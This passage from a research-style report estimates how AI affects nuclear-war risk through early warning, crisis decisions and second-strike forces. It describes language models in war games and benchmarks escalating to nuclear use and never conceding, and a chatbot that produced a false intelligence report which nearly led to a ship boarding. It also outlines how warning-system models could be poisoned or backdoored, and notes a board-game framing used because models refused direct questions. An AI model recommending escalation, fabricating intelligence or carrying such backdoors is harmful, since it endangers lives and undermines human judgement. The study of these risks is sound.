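Much less is public about other countries. China is building a network of radars and satellites for early warning. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet directly linked AI to this work. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. That would be launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack but before anything has exploded. The United States keeps this option, and outside analysts say Russia does too.

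A state that launches only after the first explosions can't start a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor. If better warning, with or without AI, leads such a state to adopt launch on warning, the change creates a new way for war to start.

### What AI would have changed in 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979 a training simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the US warning centre. In June 1980 a failed computer chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. In both cases, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system gave a warning that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and did not report it as an attack.

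AI would probably have helped most with the 1980 false alarm. Agahi describes systems that distinguish equipment failure from a real threat by looking for odd patterns in sensor readings, and numbers that change erratically for no physical reason are an easy case. The 1979 alarm is harder because good exercise data resembles a real attack, so software that compares incoming signals with known attack patterns might have classified it as real. Comparison with separate sensors showed that the 1979 alarm was false.

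AI might have helped or hurt in the 1983 false alarm. Software that combined satellite and radar data might have dismissed the alarm sooner. But sunlight reflecting off clouds at an unusual angle caused it, and machine learning is often unreliable on events unlike its training data. There are also no real nuclear missile attacks to train it on. Petrov reportedly doubted the alarm partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and Agahi thinks AI may lack that kind of context.

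*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes another kind of failure from the same period, involving VRYAN, a Soviet computer model that estimated the risk of an American first strike. People were in charge throughout, but Soviet officials biased the model by feeding it data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

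### Why fewer false alarms may not mean less risk

Suppose real attacks come at 0.1% a year and serious false alarms at 0.1 a year, or one a decade, and that the system detects every real attack. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 1\%$$

If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, to 0.01 a year, the chance that an alarm is real rises to $0.001/0.011$, or about 9%. Operators then have good reason to trust alarms more, so each remaining false alarm may be more likely to lead to a launch.

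Let $f$ be the yearly rate of false alarms and $q$ the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch. The hazard rate of this route is $fq$. If AI changes these to $f'$ and $q'$, the multiplier is

$$k_{\text{warning}} = \frac{f'}{f} \times \frac{q'}{q}$$

A tenfold cut in false alarms lowers the hazard only if $q$ rises less than tenfold. The table starts from an illustrative $q$ of 1%.

| False alarms per year | Alarms that are real | Chance of launch per false alarm | Mistaken launches per year | Multiplier |
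|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 20% | 0.2% | 2 |

$q$ could rise tenfold without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose nine false alarms in ten are so obviously wrong that nobody would launch on them, and the tenth is convincing enough to carry a 10% chance of launch. If AI removes only the nine obvious ones, the false alarm rate falls tenfold, but $q$ rises tenfold and the hazard doesn't change. To reduce the hazard, AI has to catch the false alarms that would convince people.

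How much leaders trust the warning system matters more in a crisis. If the rate of real attacks rose to the equivalent of 10% a year during a confrontation, an alarm would be real 50% of the time with the old system and 91% of the time with the new one. Many leaders who would wait at 50% might launch at 91%, even though about one alarm in eleven would still be false.

The risk from false alarms is limited if leaders judge the odds correctly. Someone who launches only when at least 90% sure, and who is right as often as that confidence implies, makes at most one mistaken launch for every nine correct ones. If the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, the chance of a mistaken launch could not exceed about 0.011% a year, however many false alarms there were. Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9% a year is about 80 times higher. Either real attacks are much more likely than 0.1% a year, or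 leaders would badly overrate alarms, or the estimate is too high. AI's effect therefore depends heavily on whether the people who receive a warning know how reliable it is.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and to miss what it did not flag. It could lead the next officer in Petrov's position to believe a false alarm. Shanahan expects the tendency to be strongest when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous, as would be the case after a missile warning. Su and colleagues add that people may gradually mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement, in which case giving a human formal authority over the decision would offer little protection.

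The evidence comes mostly from outside the nuclear field. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people during a campaign that used AI to identify targets. Missile-warning crews work differently, since they train for false alarms and compare independent sensors, so the size of their bias toward trusting AI is unknown. The Federation of American Scientists recommends measuring it with real operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

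### Decision time

AI could give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. If software combines sensor data faster and compares it with past launches, officers can dismiss a false alarm before it reaches the president or confirm a real attack sooner. Better communications would also help, because a president who trusts that orders will get through after an attack has less reason to launch before one.

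Leaders may not get to use the extra minutes. Missile flight time sets the deadline, but military staff may use the time saved to present more options or to demand a decision earlier. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, one panellist argued that slowness helps calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, by contrast, emphasises speed.

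The pressure to automate is greatest between neighbours. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister claimed that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate. No government can deliberate in 45 seconds, so it must either act on a machine's assessment or wait to see whether the explosion is nuclear. Waiting is much safer if the state's own weapons can survive the strike.

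### Poisoned data and cyberattack

AI gives attackers more ways to compromise a warning system. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they could poison the training data or tamper with the code to plant a hidden flaw, or feed the model misleading inputs once it is in use. Such an attack could cause a false alarm or suppress a real one. Large models are hard to inspect, so a flaw might go unnoticed until a crisis. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed that even systems disconnected from the internet can be compromised.

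Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games with officers, officials and academics in which some groups could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Some might have launched without it, so these percentages don't isolate the exploit's effect.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer US standards, meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's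 cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster. No public source ties the weaknesses to nuclear systems. They would matter for NC3 if it used the affected algorithms, because nuclear forces rely on cryptography to check that an order is genuine.

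Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an enemy finds them. Scharre and Depp mention work on NC3 cybersecurity that may be of this kind. But defenders may need years to install repairs on old systems, so the most dangerous period could be just after AI gets much better at finding weaknesses.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear state. AI weakens three assumptions that past reviewers could make: that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them, and that human judgement is central to decisions.

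Reviewers would first have to find out where AI already affects nuclear decisions, including through ordinary intelligence work, and then test it there. Participants at the February 2026 meeting described current models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general quality certificate would be of little use. The participants favoured testing operators and software together.

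Such a review could reduce risk even if it led a government to reject AI, since it would also uncover faults already in the system. It is one of the few measures here that a state can take alone and without revealing secrets to a rival. But a review only helps if the government acts on its findings, and the public usually can't tell whether the government has done so.

### Commitments to human control

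Five of the nine nuclear states have officially committed to some form of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Pakistan, France, the United Kingdom and the United States also endorsed a 2024 international blueprint with similar language.

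A more generous count adds Russia and India, for a total of seven, and leaves out only Israel and North Korea. But Su and colleagues found support in Russia and India mainly among experts and retired officers rather than in official commitments.

The promises also differ in what they cover. The 2022 text covers the information behind a decision but, as Shanahan points out, doesn't mention AI. The Biden–Xi agreement mentions AI but covers only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI assessment would still comply with it. None of the commitments defines human control, and a rival can't verify it from outside. They also aren't binding, so a later government could drop them.

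Kimball suggests going beyond the existing promises with regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Those promises are still useful because they make it harder for a state to automate launch openly. They do much less about false warnings, since most plans for AI in NC3 already leave the final decision to a person.

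### Automated nuclear threats

A state might automate launch on purpose. The Soviet Union came close with Perimetr, also called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if an attack killed the leadership. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version.

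Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments concern a more aggressive use, letting a machine decide whether to carry out a nuclear threat. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down, which may make the threat more believable.

In the first experiment, in 2023, 800 members of the British public read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and issued a vague warning to NATO. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. Half were told that Putin would decide whether to carry it out, and half that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Compared with the human-controlled threat, the automated one raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the share who strongly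 opposed defying Russia from 10.9% to 20%.

A second experiment with about 1,060 people dropped the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

The third involved 117 members of the UK Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

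These results show a possible motive for automating launch, but probably overstate it. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this, and might prefer to bluff. The experiments also measured reactions to a threat, not how often such a system would launch by mistake. The public thought an accident was more likely with automation, by about 13 points in the first experiment, while the MPs' answers showed no significant difference.

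AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to give launch decisions to machines. That seems right for states with secure forces and a clear line of succession. The most likely exception, which Long identifies, is a leader who fears a surprise attack but doesn't trust a successor or the generals.

### The size of the multiplier

Published work doesn't support a firm number for this effect. Long judges that the extra risk of false alarms from AI is "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing semi-automated system. Shanahan thinks the risks would probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortened decision times or reduced human involvement. These views are compatible because Long is discussing sensors, while Shanahan is discussing decisions.

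In the 2024 survey of nuclear forecasters, experts expected that removing high-risk AI from NC3 would cut the total risk by 20%. If that whole cut comes from mistaken launches, and these make up half of the total risk, a rough calculation puts the experts' implied multiplier at $0.5/(0.5 - 0.2)$, or about 1.7. The same calculation with the superforecasters' figures gives about 6, which is implausibly high and suggests that they expected much of the benefit to come in other ways, perhaps through better relations between the five states. The experts' 1.7 may be too high for the same reason.

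For 2026, a multiplier of 1 is reasonable because the AI now in NC3 seems to be limited and mostly in sensors. For the 2030s, a range of 0.5 to 2 fits the evidence better. In the worked example, a tenfold cut in false alarms gives a multiplier of 0.5 if the chance of launching on a false alarm rises fivefold, and 2 if it rises twentyfold. A central value slightly above 1, perhaps 1.2, gives some weight to the experts' view.

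Automated launch, and launch on warning in states that don't use it now, need their own terms in the sum over routes. Their baseline rates are near zero, so applying a multiplier would hide the risk they add. If there were a 2% chance that some state had an automated launch system switched on in a given year, and such a system had a 0.5% chance per year of launching by mistake, this would add 0.01 percentage points to the annual rate.

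Mistaken launches would contribute about 0.07 percentage points of the experts' 0.19% baseline. Multiplying that contribution by 0.5 to 2 gives a total of 0.16% to 0.26%. With the superforecasters' figures, the total stays close to 0.05% across the same range of multipliers.

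## Judging the effect of AI advice and intelligence in a crisis

A nuclear war could also grow out of a crisis in which every warning sensor works. AI can change the hazard rate of this route in two ways. False intelligence can start a crisis that would not otherwise have happened, and AI advice can change what leaders do once they are in one. Let $n$ be the yearly number of serious crises between nuclear states, and $g$ the chance that a crisis grows into a nuclear war above the severity threshold. If AI changes these to $n'$ and $g'$, the multiplier is

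$$k_{\text{crisis}} = \frac{n'}{n} \times \frac{g'}{g}$$

Evidence about $n'$ comes from one reported near miss and from targeting errors in a conventional war. Evidence about $g'$ comes from experiments in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play leaders or advise them.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

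*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. One source said the report "almost started a war". Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and halted the operation.

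CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that nobody has explained what led officials to discover the error. That matters a lot for estimating a rate, because a routine check would usually catch the next false report too, whereas officials who were suspicious by luck might miss it.

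The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Three senior Democratic senators asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts but no Chinese officials. One analyst, Shen Yi of Fudan University, argued that the two countries could, without sharing algorithms or sensitive data, agree on ways to stop technical failures from escalating.

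### From one near miss to a rate

One event in a year is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average from 0.03 to 5.6 events a year. The true count for 2026 may be higher, since the public knows about this case only through a leak. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

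Converting near misses into a hazard rate requires three more numbers. Suppose that officials fail to catch one such error in five, that a boarding has a 5% chance of leading to fighting between American and Chinese forces, and that the fighting has a 1% chance of growing into a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. One false report a year would then add 0.01 percentage points to the annual rate. The median nuclear expert's baseline is 0.19%, or about 0.12% without mistaken launches, so the multiplier would be about 1.08. But all three numbers are guesses, and uncertainty about the number of false reports is enough by itself to put the added risk anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.06 percentage points.

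People made this kind of mistake before AI. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 killed three people. Neither incident led to fighting, so 5% may be too high for a boarding, but two cases are too few to tell.

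The multiplier should therefore count only the errors that AI adds, minus those it prevents. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because analysts can feel more confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Her view is plausible and consistent with automation bias, but nobody has published error rates for intelligence reports written with and without AI.

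### Targeting in the Iran war

Keating reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war with the help of the Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir. The school in Minab was one of them, probably because the system held outdated data.

At that pace, an error rate of one in a thousand means a mistaken strike every day, and a human check on each target can easily become a formality. Shanahan, the retired general, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder, an AI news site, also reports him saying that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

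Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have retaliated with them for the Minab strike. In a war with China or Russia, the same kind of error could destroy a nuclear command post that analysts had listed as something else, and the other side might think an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. Institutional checks look weaker, as CNN found no single standard across the US military for verifying AI-generated information. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

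### Language models in simulated crises

In an early war game from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another game that year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the scenario did.

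The most detailed simulation so far is by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. A turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent.
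2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Now and then the software replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the player affected knew it was an accident. These accidents happened at least once in 86% of games.

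| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts, or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical (battlefield) nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games. This probably overstates how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because it includes every option higher on the escalation ladder, and one of those is only a threat. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out war was rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its slightly lower choices to all-out war.

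No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more often in games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%, partly because opponents had come to expect restraint. Claude escalated about equally far with or without a deadline. However, six open-ended games is a small sample, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

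### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's games show how a crisis develops but are too few to measure small differences. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead collected a very large number of answers to short multiple-choice questions. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Filling in different countries and extra sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses.

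In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear state whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM), and almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

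All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again.

The share of answers that were nuclear options also varied by country. Averaged across models, it was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since a few states do threaten early nuclear use. For three of the eight models, the share rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the prompt included sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible.

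### The same question in Japanese

Language can matter even more than the country. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional state on the last move of a board game. Only that state had nuclear weapons, its enemy could not retaliate, and the prompt said the leadership expected to win. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages and three situations.

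When the state was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When launching was the only way to win, the language barely changed its launch rate. In the already-winning case, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

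The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral consequences and lost lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped the models' associations, although no one outside the companies can check the training data.

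Adding an instruction to write out the analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. A military that customises a chatbot could accidentally change its advice by adding a similar instruction. Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese, so the results don't show how the models would advise officials in Moscow or Beijing.

### Why these percentages are not hazard rates

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, with very different results.

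| Experiment | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | Tactical threshold crossed in 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Tactical threshold crossed in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game, no retaliation possible | Launch in 100% of English runs |

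Repetition explains part of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 48% of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come mostly from the rules, the stories and the loose definition of nuclear use.

Those rules rewarded escalation. Payne's games all ended with a winner, and some prompts told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. A concession brings a player closer to losing such a game, but it can help end a real crisis, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Touchent deliberately made launching the best move, and chose the board-game framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

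Fixed options also distort the answers, because the benchmark left out conditional offers, consulting allies, private messages and asking for more information. A second look at the information is what stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Jensen and colleagues tested this problem by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, but most of the alternatives they gave were close to a listed option, so this flaw looks smaller than the effect of the game rules.

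The lack of a human comparison is more serious. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of scenarios would be a calming influence if experts would do so in 30% of the same scenarios, but dangerous if they would do so in only 2%. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers and recommend that future studies collect them. Lamparth's team compared models with experts, but used older models and included no nuclear options. Developers have also released newer generations of the models in Payne's games since then. The newer models' behaviour could differ in either direction, so the old percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

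Leaders can also ignore advice. Let $w$ be the share of crises in which leaders follow AI advice in place of the human advice they would otherwise have followed. Let $\rho$ be the chance of nuclear war in those crises divided by the chance under human advice. Then

$$\frac{g'}{g} = 1 + w(\rho - 1)$$

| Share of crises in which leaders follow AI ($w$) | AI advice halves the risk ($\rho = 0.5$) | AI advice triples the risk ($\rho = 3$) |
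|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2 |

Even very aggressive advice does little harm if leaders rarely follow it. But $w$ can be high even when humans make every decision, because AI may write the summary a leader reads and choose the options the leader sees. Existing commitments to human control mostly don't cover this kind of influence.

The experiments tested models as sole decision-makers or advisers, so they provide evidence about $\rho$ but not $w$. The evidence about $\rho$ consists only of warning signs. Models made no concessions in Payne's games, gave unstable answers, and reacted strongly to wording and deadlines. Instability matters more if a frightened leader asks one system once than if several advisers check each other's work.

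### How AI could make crises safer

The best-developed case for using AI is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Payne argues that models could test deterrence plans and alliance commitments in thousands of games, far more than human players could manage. Even a model that escalates too readily may be useful, because it can expose a dangerous step that more restrained colleagues would miss. The risk is that planners take the simulation as a forecast, conclude that the enemy never backs down, and prepare to strike first. Payne says the models need calibrating against human behaviour before anyone relies on them.

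AI translation could help leaders exchange offers faster and with fewer misunderstandings. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's first settlement offers. The hotline set up afterward removed most of that delay, so AI translation would now probably help mainly by catching ambiguous wording or by helping lower-level officers on opposing ships and aircraft talk to each other.

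AI can also help states watch each other. During the war scare of 1983, AI analysis of satellite images and ship movements might have shown Soviet officials that most American forces were not preparing for war. This kind of monitoring is spreading. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese firm, Jing'an, says it tracked more than 100 US warships in early 2026 from ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate US stealth communications, but they find the trend worrying. Schuler recounts that an Iran-linked user collected targeting material on the US Navy with Claude before Anthropic stopped the activity. The same data can show that a fleet is staying put or help someone attack it, so better monitoring doesn't always calm a crisis.

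The largest potential benefit of AI in a crisis may be better-informed leaders. A system that traced each claim in an intelligence report to its source, and flagged claims with only one source, might have stopped the report on the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. It could also catch human errors, which were common long before chatbots. In Feng's article, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly argues for checking information against several sources. But a checker that relies on the same model and data as the analyst could repeat the analyst's mistake and make it look confirmed.

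None of the experiments tests these benefits, so their absence from the results is no evidence that they are small.

### A provisional range and how to improve it

For 2026, a crisis multiplier of about 1.1 seems reasonable, allowing for a few extra false reports and little direct influence of AI on leaders in nuclear crises. For the 2030s, a range of 0.75 to 2 covers what happens if leaders follow AI in half of all crises and its advice either halves or triples the risk. The central estimate within that range is a matter of judgement, and the evidence doesn't rule out a value below 1.

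If crises accounted for all of the experts' baseline risk other than mistaken launches, this range would put their total at 0.16% to 0.31% a year. The superforecasters' total would change from 0.048% to between 0.037% and 0.092%. The crisis multiplier affects their total much more than the warning multiplier does, because mistaken launches are such a small share of it. The true effect should be somewhat smaller for both groups, because some of the risk attributed here to crises comes from planned first strikes.

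False reports would be the easiest part to measure. Inspectors could take a random sample of intelligence reports written with and without AI, check them against the original sources, and record how many errors each group contained and at what stage someone caught them. They should count all reports that led to military preparations, not just a sample. The results would give a rate of near misses and show whether AI adds errors or replaces human ones.

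Measuring the effect of AI advice requires war games that randomly assign an AI adviser to some groups of experienced officials and not to others. Researchers would record how often players followed the advice and how far the crisis escalated. They should test the systems that governments use, because Jensen and colleagues note that added instructions, documents and tools can change a model's behaviour. The games would also need to let players wait, check information or concede.

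Such a study would have to be large. If players without AI used nuclear weapons in 10% of games, researchers would need about 690 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and about 200 to detect a doubling. They would need fewer games if they used a finer measure, such as the highest level of force each side reached. But they would then have to judge how much a given rise in force increases the chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, and there are no data on that from real crises.

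## Judging the effect on second-strike forces and motives for war

If a country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack, its leader can wait during an ambiguous warning or an escalating crisis without losing the ability to retaliate. AI could weaken this second-strike capability by helping a rival find hidden missiles, shoot down the ones that survive, or block the orders to launch them. AI could also give states a new reason to fight, because a government might attack to stop a rival from building AI that would let the rival dominate everyone else.

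### Why fear of a first strike is dangerous

Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance $x$ that a rival is about to launch a nuclear attack. Waiting costs $A$ if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't. Striking first costs $B$, the damage from whatever weapons the rival has left. On this crude reckoning, striking first looks better when

$$x > \frac{B}{A}$$

If both sides have secure forces, $B$ is about as large as $A$, so striking first makes no sense unless an attack is nearly certain. If a first strike cut the damage by 90%, a leader who saw a 15% chance of attack would have a reason to strike first. In practice, the damage would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of surviving weapons, because even a few warheads can destroy several large cities.

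All of these quantities are beliefs. A leader who wrongly thinks that AI has located the rival's missiles sees the same choice as one who is right. A rival that learns of this belief has more reason to expect an attack, so its own $x$ rises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

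The weaker side usually has less to gain from striking first, since it can't disarm its rival and would suffer the retaliation anyway. It has better options, but each carries its own risk:

- **Dispersal.** It can send mobile launchers into the countryside and submarines to sea. But Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that a rival who sees the preparations may want to attack before the weapons scatter.
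- **Launch on warning.** It can adopt this policy, which exposes it to false alarms.
- **Delegation.** It can let officers or machines launch if the leadership is dead or out of contact. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the American version of this argument, in which hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time for a human response.

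### How much an attacker has to find

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons. If an attacker has a chance $p$ of finding and destroying each of $n$ hidden weapons, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is $p^n$.

| Chance of destroying each one | 1 submarine at sea | 10 submarines at sea | 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
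| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even at 90%, about ten of the hundred launchers would survive. Small forces are much more exposed. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines and usually has one on patrol.

Assuming that each submarine's survival is independent of the others' overstates the chance that some will survive, because one unexpected breakthrough in sensing, or one flaw in a shared communications system, could expose every submarine at once. States protect themselves against this by keeping several kinds of weapon that would fail for different reasons.

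### Mobile missiles

In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn published a RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, based on workshops with experts who looked ahead to 2040. They wrote that using AI to track mobile missiles might threaten deterrence, and warned that it could be destabilising even if it worked only well enough to create doubt. Satellites and image recognition have improved greatly since.

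Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions occur over land in about 30% of hours. In 2021 weather data, two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at once for only 64 hours of the year. Continuous tracking therefore requires radar, which works at night and through cloud.

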